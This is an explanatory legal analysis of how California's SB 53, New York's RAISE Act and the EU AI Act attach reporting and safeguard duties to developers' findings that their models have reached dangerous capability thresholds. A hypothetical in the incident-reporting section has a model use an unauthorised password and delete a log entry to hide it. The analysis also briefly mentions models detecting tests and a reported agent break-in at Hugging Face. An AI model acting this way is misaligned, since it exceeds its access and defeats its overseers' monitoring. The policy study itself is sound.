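# Legal duties that follow when an AI developer finds its own model dangerously capable

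## What is a capability threshold finding, and why do laws attach duties to it?

Companies that build the most powerful AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network without human help. Most large developers have published documents that set out in advance what level of these abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Each such level is a capability threshold. A developer makes a threshold finding when it concludes that its own model has reached one, and an inability conclusion when it concludes that the model has not.

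Until 2025, a threshold finding had consequences mainly because the company had promised them. Three bodies of law now attach consequences too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The third is the European Union's AI Act, which has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Under all three, a developer's conclusions about its own model help determine what it must report, which safeguards it must add and sometimes whether it may release the model, and no government agency has to make the finding first.

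### How a developer reaches a finding

The work starts with a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to harm, including who would misuse the model, what stops them today, and which obstacle the model would remove. The state laws contain a coarse threat model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the online archive AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

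The developer uses the threat model to write a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model is at High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and at Critical if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

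*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's threshold for cyberattacks as of early 2025, which a model reaches if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. No test measures that reduction directly. Developers cannot ask a volunteer to build a weapon or attack a power grid, so they use stand-ins such as exam questions, laboratory planning exercises and simulated networks, then argue from the results how much of a threat the model poses.

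A developer may need a long argument to get from a test score to a threshold finding. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of their own subject. Yet in the assessment of o3 it published in April 2025, OpenAI described its models as only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI's threshold concerned help to novices, and a high score on an expert's exam does not establish how far a novice would get with the model.

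Test results also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that breaks into the simulated network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too early. Bommasani and colleagues found that evaluators had only a limited set of elicitation techniques and no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. They also cited evidence that models can often detect a test, so a test may understate what a model would do in use. Concluding that a model lacks a capability therefore depends much more on the quality of the testing than finding that it has crossed a threshold does.

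A finding is a judgement by people inside the company, on evidence that will often support more than one answer. At OpenAI, for example, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership then makes the final decision.

A developer may not reach a definite yes or no on whether its model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model under development. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, identified the model as Astra and reported that the announcement was based on preliminary internal evaluations. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In May 2025 Anthropic had similarly added safeguards to Claude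 Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Applying a threshold's safeguards without concluding that the model has reached it is called precautionary activation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "cannot rule out" findings, along with early-warning alerts, among the announcements that several developers made in 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no rule on whether such a finding counts as reaching a threshold, so that depends on what the developer wrote in its own document.

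A threshold finding describes what a model can do and leaves open how likely harm is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports capability thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) because capability is more directly linked to possible hazards than computing power is, and developers can currently measure it more easily than risk. The Forum concedes that a capability threshold may miss how people will actually use a system after release. A model that crosses the threshold can still be released if its safeguards are strong enough.

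### Coverage turns on computing power, duties on capability

These laws use two kinds of threshold. Some thresholds determine which companies the law covers, using measures such as computing power and revenue. Capability thresholds then affect which duties a covered company has for a particular model.

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out their capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two numbers (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general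 business law*, 2026). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall under the European rules but outside both state laws.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues gave several reasons, including that algorithms keep getting more efficient and that developers now devote more of their computing power to running models instead of training them. They would use it only as a quick first filter. They were even more skeptical of generic measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just done. California's legislature still used a size test, to spare smaller developers the heavier paperwork.

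Computing power is an attractive threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas it learns what a model can do only after building and testing it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a rule can hardly require action before the developer can know that the rule applies. A duty based on capability must therefore come after a test, which someone has to run. Bommasani and colleagues also warned against letting companies alone decide whether a law covers them, citing an earlier New York AI law that did so and led to widespread "null compliance." SB 53 addresses this concern for coverage by directing California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who falls within them. It has no equivalent instruction for the capability thresholds.

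In Europe, a model's capability can bring it under the rules as well as shape what its developer must do. The AI Act lets the regulator consider criteria besides computing power when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, including capability evaluations and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that the computing-power threshold misses.

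### From voluntary frameworks to law

Anthropic published the first framework built on capability thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Another 11 companies have now adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI model evaluator METR, found the same three elements in every policy it had examined by August 2024: thresholds for abilities such as weapons development and cyberattack, tests to show when a model is getting close to them, and tighter security and deployment measures in response. But the companies could rewrite these policies when they liked, and no regulator could penalise a company for ignoring its own.

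California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, would have done much more than hold companies to their own commitments. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also provided for outside auditors and a state board to oversee the scheme. Because the statute would have set the standard, a developer's own threshold would have mattered much less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be as dangerous.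 But he accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for a better approach. Their report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, appeared in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". Trusting means recognising that developers know things about their models that nobody else knows, and verifying means making sure that others can check developers' claims, with help from outside evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

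Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The legislature said it was moving from promises to duties because some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. A large frontier developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework that was previously voluntary. The developer still largely chooses what goes into it. The framework must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but the law sets no level of its own, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite findings, both correct, because they set different thresholds.

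Anthropic's change from voluntary promises to legal duties was small. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and explained that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The older policy continues alongside the framework, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it largely into line with California's law. The EU had legislated earlier, in 2024. Its Code of Practice asks signatories to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk set in advance and based on what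 a model can do, and to use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Why lawmakers rely on the developer's own finding

The argument for this design is mainly that developers have better information about their models than outsiders do. Before release, the developer may be the only party with access to the model. It also employs many of the people who know how to test the model, and can do so during training, when an outside body might not know the model exists. If a legislature set the capability levels itself, it would be setting them for a technology that changes within months. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a response to that problem: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers learn enough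 to write better rules later.

The developer has the best information about whether its model has crossed a threshold, but it also has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't. If it makes a threshold finding, it may have to build expensive safeguards, tell a regulator or the public about the danger, and hold a product back while competitors sell theirs. Concluding that the model lacks the capability spares it most of this. Because the evidence is often ambiguous, a company could lean towards that conclusion without anyone there lying.

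Bommasani and colleagues compared the problem to earlier cases in other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company kept calling such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI developers of the same motives, though some commenters on their draft thought the comparison unfair to companies that already publish safety reports. They drew a narrower parallel, that a company may hold the best evidence about its product's dangers and have a financial reason to keep it quiet. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI also concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

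How much verification SB 53 provides is debatable. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and protects certain employees who report dangers, but developers still make the finding themselves. The New York and EU laws also start with the developer's own finding, but their regulators and dates differ.

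| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fullest duties above $500 million in group revenue | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| **Who sets the capability thresholds** | The developer, in its frontier AI framework | The developer, in its frontier AI framework | The developer, as systemic risk tiers under the Code |
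| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office of the European Commission |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

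## What must a developer do after a finding in California and New York?

New York's legislature copied most of SB 53 into the amended RAISE Act, much of it word for word, so one example covers both laws. In this example, a large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco and New York, and its engineers are using an unreleased model to write and review its code. Its frontier AI framework sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can break into a well-defended corporate network with no human help. On 10 February 2027, the testing team reports that the model has done this in a simulated network, and the safety committee makes a threshold finding. The company hopes to release the model in June.

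Neither state's law requires the developer to tell anyone about the finding the same day. It must first do what its own framework requires. Later, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, and it must publish a report if it releases the model.

### Safeguards come from the developer's own framework

As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, listed in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Three of them bear directly on a finding. The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them (paragraph 2), how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments (paragraph 3), and how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when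 deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally" (paragraph 4).

These paragraphs govern what the framework must contain. The same subdivision requires a large frontier developer to implement its framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it does not. Suppose the company's framework promises that only a small, vetted group of engineers may use any model at the cyber threshold, and that the company will not release such a model until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards. From 10 February, California law requires the company to keep both promises. If the framework instead promises only that senior managers will consider additional safeguards where appropriate, the company could probably comply by having them discuss the question, even if they added no safeguards.

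SB 53 sets no threshold of its own, prescribes no safeguards and forbids no releases. The California Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. But if a large frontier developer's SB 53 framework included a promise like OpenAI's not to release High models without sufficient safeguards, the developer would break the law by releasing one without them. The developer itself would judge whether its safeguards were sufficient.

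Under paragraph (3), a framework that defined thresholds but attached no mitigations to them would not comply, and the attorney general could act against the developer over the document itself. Vague wording is harder to challenge because the developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a few general sentences arguably do that.

Paragraph (4) is hard to apply to the imagined company because it ties the review to a decision about deployment or extensive internal use, and the company already made that decision when it put its model to work before 10 February. SB 53 does not define "extensively", and it has no express rule that a new finding reopens that decision. The company has to turn to whatever it wrote under paragraph (10), which covers how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.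 Paragraph (7) is also relevant because it covers the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied this model's weights would have a capable hacking tool, but the developer again decides how strong the protection should be.

The framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but no clause requires an assessor to check the 10 February finding before the company acts on it. The same would be true if the company had reached the opposite conclusion.

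These duties apply only to large frontier developers. If the company's corporate group had earned $400 million the year before, the company would not need a framework, and the finding would not require it to add safeguards or report the result. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about any model it released.

### The confidential summary of internal use

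While the model stays inside the company, the internal-use summary is the only routine report that could mention the finding. Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its own models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. If the company sent its last summary on 31 January, the office might not learn of the finding until the end of April.

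The duty covers "any" assessment, but a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise. Paragraph (10) partly closes this gap by requiring the framework to describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use. A developer that promises an assessment and then skips it has broken its own framework. The developer still chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess.

The company might also argue that its February test does not count, because the test measured the model's capabilities in preparation for the June release, whereas the duty covers assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It could add that its own engineers have no wish to attack anyone. This reading would be strained, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model can do that from inside the company that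 built it. Still, the statute does not list what a summary must contain or expressly require the developer to name each threshold its model has reached.

The statute gives the office few instructions about what to do with the summary once it arrives. The office must review the critical safety incident reports that developers send, but no clause requires it to review internal-use summaries. It must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its annual report to the legislature and governor, due from 1 January 2027, covers only incidents. The statute expressly lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The chapter also gives the office no power to order a pause, a second test or a stronger safeguard.

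Members of the public cannot obtain the summary either. SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act, along with incident reports and reports from employees. The California Legislature explained that such documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model breaks into networks. Secrecy also makes it easier for the company to be frank, since customers and competitors should not be able to obtain its findings through a records request. But nobody outside the state government can compare what the company tells the office with what it tells everyone else.

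### The public transparency report

The company must publicly report its February assessment only if it releases the model. Under section 22757.12(c), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

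The company must therefore summarise the February assessment and its result in June. Readers should be able to learn that the model reached the cyber threshold and what the company did about it. The duty covers only assessments made under the framework, so the company could leave out a researcher's informal experiment, even if the result was more alarming.

SB 53 requires no transparency report in two situations. The first is if the company cancels the June release and keeps using the model internally, even for years. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The second is if researchers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities and discover that a model already on sale passed the threshold long ago. The duty applies to the release of a new or substantially modified model, and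 retesting an old model doesn't make it either. The company's framework might require an announcement in both situations, but only if the company chose to include that requirement.

The company can also redact what it publishes. Section 22757.12(f) permits redactions needed to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws. A company reporting a cyber finding would have an obvious reason to withhold details, such as which weaknesses the model exploited. It would have to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind it allowed, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

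It is hard to see why public safety would require the company to hide the bare fact that the model reached a threshold. But no official approves redactions in advance, and the section does not require the company to hand over the original on request. The five-year retention rule is therefore useful mainly to an attorney general who already has a reason to investigate.

### Why a finding is not a critical safety incident

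Both state laws set much shorter deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, and both use the same four-part definition of such an incident. A threshold finding alone does not meet any part of that definition.

Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same applies to unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, tampering with them or copying them out. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts, which appears to mean more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, the scale that defines such a risk. The February test involved a break-in to a simulated network and harmed nobody. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was real, but it would qualify under these three parts of the definition only if it caused an injury or damage on that scale.

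The remaining part concerns deception and requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose that on 1 March an engineer at the imagined company notices a gap in the logs. Investigators find that the model, during a routine coding job, used a password nobody had given it and then deleted the log entry that would have exposed this. The model deceived its developer and defeated the monitoring, and nobody was testing its honesty at the time. Whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk is less clear, since neither law explains how to measure an increase. The February finding matters because a weak model that deletes a log entry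 poses little danger to the outside world, while the same act by a model that can break into defended networks is much better evidence that it could attack someone without its developer noticing. A threshold finding that was not reportable as an incident when the company made it can therefore help make a later act of deception reportable.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests meant to provoke deception. If the model had tampered with the monitoring during the February exercise, the exception would not have applied on a natural reading, because the team designed that exercise to measure hacking. The company would then have had to assess whether the deception demonstrated enough added risk.

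This definition poorly serves one of the California Legislature's stated reasons for incident reporting, which was to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A company may discover such a capability months before anyone uses it to do harm, but the discovery does not start the reporting deadline. One argument for leaving findings out is that a finding, unlike an injury, has no clear date, because it is a judgement that may take weeks of testing. An office that received every worrying test result within days might also struggle to pick out the serious ones. But leaving findings out makes the internal-use summary the state's only regular source of information about capabilities before release, and the summary can arrive months after a finding.

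California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief description of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. This duty also requires an incident, so a company that made an alarming finding and feared that someone was about to exploit the capability would not have to report it under this clause until one of the four definitions of an incident applied.

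### New York shortens the deadline and creates a regulator

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten subjects. California requires a framework covering the same ten subjects, but it must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a framework that promises only to consider safeguards where appropriate, though it does not specify which safeguards the company must choose.

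The two states' deadlines differ most for incident reports. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has. In the example, suppose investigators confirm on 12 March that the model deleted the log entry, and the safety committee formally concludes on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. If the facts known on 12 March already supported a reasonable belief, the New York report is due on 15 March, even though the committee has not yet reached its conclusion. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but its statute leaves unclear whether a developer discovers an incident by learning the facts or by classifying them. The California report would be due on 27 March if the period starts when the developer learns the facts, and on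 4 April if it starts when the committee classifies them. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

New York keeps the three-month default for the internal-use summary, but a developer can use another reasonable schedule only if the regulator agrees to it. The imagined company could tell California that it will report once a year, provided that is reasonable, but New York could insist on quarterly summaries.

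New York's regulator may also send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, considering factors such as the severity of an incident and the need for coordination. It must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law, so a finding in a summary could reach the attorney general by a route that SB 53 does not spell out. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes going further by using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for states to share confidential frontier safety reports.

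The RAISE Act exempts these documents from New York's public records law, but the exemption mistakenly refers to internal-use assessments reported under section 1421, when the duty to report them is in section 1422. A court would probably correct for this, because section 1421 requires no such report and the exemption would otherwise protect nothing. The act also provides for confidential submission and exempts any report that the regulator passes to another government body.

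New York's regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, and section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include requiring information after a critical safety incident and having frameworks sent directly to the office, but the office is not limited to these. On its face, this power could support a rule that developers report every threshold finding within a set number of days, which would fill the largest gap in the statute without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power, though SB 53 lets it make rules about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own.

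New York has spent the autumn of 2026 setting up oversight and enforcement of the RAISE Act. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that the governor had said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act does not prescribe any particular safeguard. Section 1429 clearly supports new reporting rules, but a mandatory kill switch would be harder to defend as a rule that merely implements the act. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027.

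Failure to register is the only thing in either law that can make it illegal to develop or operate a model. Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must name the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The office can ask for more information, but the act does not make permission depend on what the model can do. The imagined company may therefore keep running its model after the February finding if it has met both conditions.

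New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It covers the imagined company's unreleased model because the company has engineers in New York. A company that built and used its model entirely in California would have no duties under the act for that model until it began operating in New York.

### The release ban that New York dropped

A finding would have had a very different role under the version of New York's RAISE Act that both houses passed on 12 June 2025. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* records that passage and the governor's signature on 19 December. The March 2026 amendments repealed and replaced the Act's main article.

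The June text is S. 6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Section 1421(2) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A separate clause required the developer to have appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deployment, regardless of what it had committed to in its own document.

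The ban also covered a company's internal use of its own model, because the June bill counted using a model as deploying it. The bill made exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. The imagined company uses its model for ordinary coding, and much of that work would have counted as deployment. It would therefore have had to consider in February, rather than wait until June, whether continued internal use posed an unreasonable risk.

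Developers would also have had to record the specific tests they relied on and the results, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. The attorney general could have obtained the developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions and asked a court for an injunction. Under the final law, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, but its section on violations does not mention injunctions.

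| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | RAISE bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards after a finding** | Those in the developer's framework | Those in the framework, which must describe them in detail | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk, whatever the developer's document promised |
| **Release** | No ban in the statute | No ban based on capability | Banned where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
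| **Summary of internal-use assessments** | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | None |
| **Incidents that need no injury** | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Several kinds, including failed controls and escaped weights, with evidence of increased risk |
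| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Records** | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Same as SB 53 | Replicable test records, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years |

Under the June text, a finding would have been evidence of whether the company was breaking the law. The attorney general could have used the test records to show what the company knew on 10 February, argued that its safeguards were too weak for a model that capable, and asked a court to stop the release. The finding alone would not have decided the case, because the risk from a dangerous model may be reasonable if its safeguards are strong.

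A finding could have mattered even more in cases of misuse. The June bill attributed harm by another person to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. A company that had recorded its model's ability to break into networks would have struggled to call such attacks unforeseeable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law replaced this causation test with a broader standard, which SB 53 shares. The test in both laws is now whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. Risks can more easily count as catastrophic under this wording, but with the ban gone, it only widens what developers must describe, assess and report.

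Removing the ban therefore reduced the legal risk that a finding creates for the company, because a finding can no longer serve as evidence that a release is unlawful for being too risky. It also made more of the company's duties depend on making a finding. The June bill would have required appropriate safeguards for an unreasonably dangerous model even if the developer had concluded that the model was harmless. Under the final laws, a developer that reaches an inability conclusion usually owes none of the safeguards its framework reserves for models above the threshold, unless it applies them as a precaution.

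Hochul had some reason to complain that the June bill was not specific enough. It did not say how much risk was unreasonable, so the imagined company could not have told from it how strong its safeguards had to be. The final law is more certain because it lets each developer write its own standard, but that certainty does little for the public when the developer's framework is vague.

### Federal law could override both states

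SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California and New York can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the federal reports. This substitution does not extend to the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

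Federal pressure has not displaced either law so far. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself pre-empt state law, and that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court.

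Congress could suspend the state laws by statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering state laws related to AI development, which is what SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate. If Congress suspended them without an equivalent federal duty, the imagined company's framework would again be a voluntary promise under California and New York law.

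A Senate draft would also override state AI laws but take the opposite approach on substance. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Under the Senate version, a finding like the one on 10 February could again help decide whether a company may release its model, as it would have under New York's June bill, and a federal authority could act on it.

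## What must a developer do after a finding under the EU Code of Practice?

The imagined company also plans to sell its model in the European Union in June 2027, which will bring it under the AI Act. In California and New York, its duties after the 10 February finding came mostly from promises in its own framework. European law requires the company to test for dangerous capabilities even if it never promised to. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has also agreed to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable.

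### A binding duty and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including American companies that sell in Europe. Systemic risks come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage, for example to public health or security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises the providers' duties: they must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Article sets no capability thresholds of its own.

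The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the detailed work in ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory that breaks a measure does not automatically break the law. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself before fining it. Following the Code also does not prove conclusively that a company has complied with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the advantages of signing. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and when it sets a fine, it may count the commitments they have kept in their favour.

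Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to extracts from the Commission's website collected by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic has also signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A developer that does not sign the Code can use different methods, but it must still comply with Article 55 and explain to the AI Office how it does so. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code, so the developer should expect the AI Office to judge its methods against the Code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how these developers work.

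The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the digital omnibus, do not appear to have changed the duties described here. The amendments mainly delay and simplify the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes hiring software. Nemko Digital, writing after the amendments, lists the same duties for models with systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models also began on schedule.

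### What the AI Office knows before the finding

The AI Office should learn that the company's model exists long before anyone tests whether it can hack. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. The Commission expects developers to estimate this total before the main training run starts, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. The notification must state the amount of computing power and how the developer estimated it, but it doesn't have to cover what the model can do. California and New York do not require a developer to announce that it is training a model.

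A signatory must approve a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's equivalent of the frontier AI framework in the state laws, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. California does not require the company to send the state an unredacted copy.

Measure 4.1 of the Code also requires a company to define its systemic risk tiers in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company cannot leave out hacking, because Samwald and colleagues list large-scale cyberattack among four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

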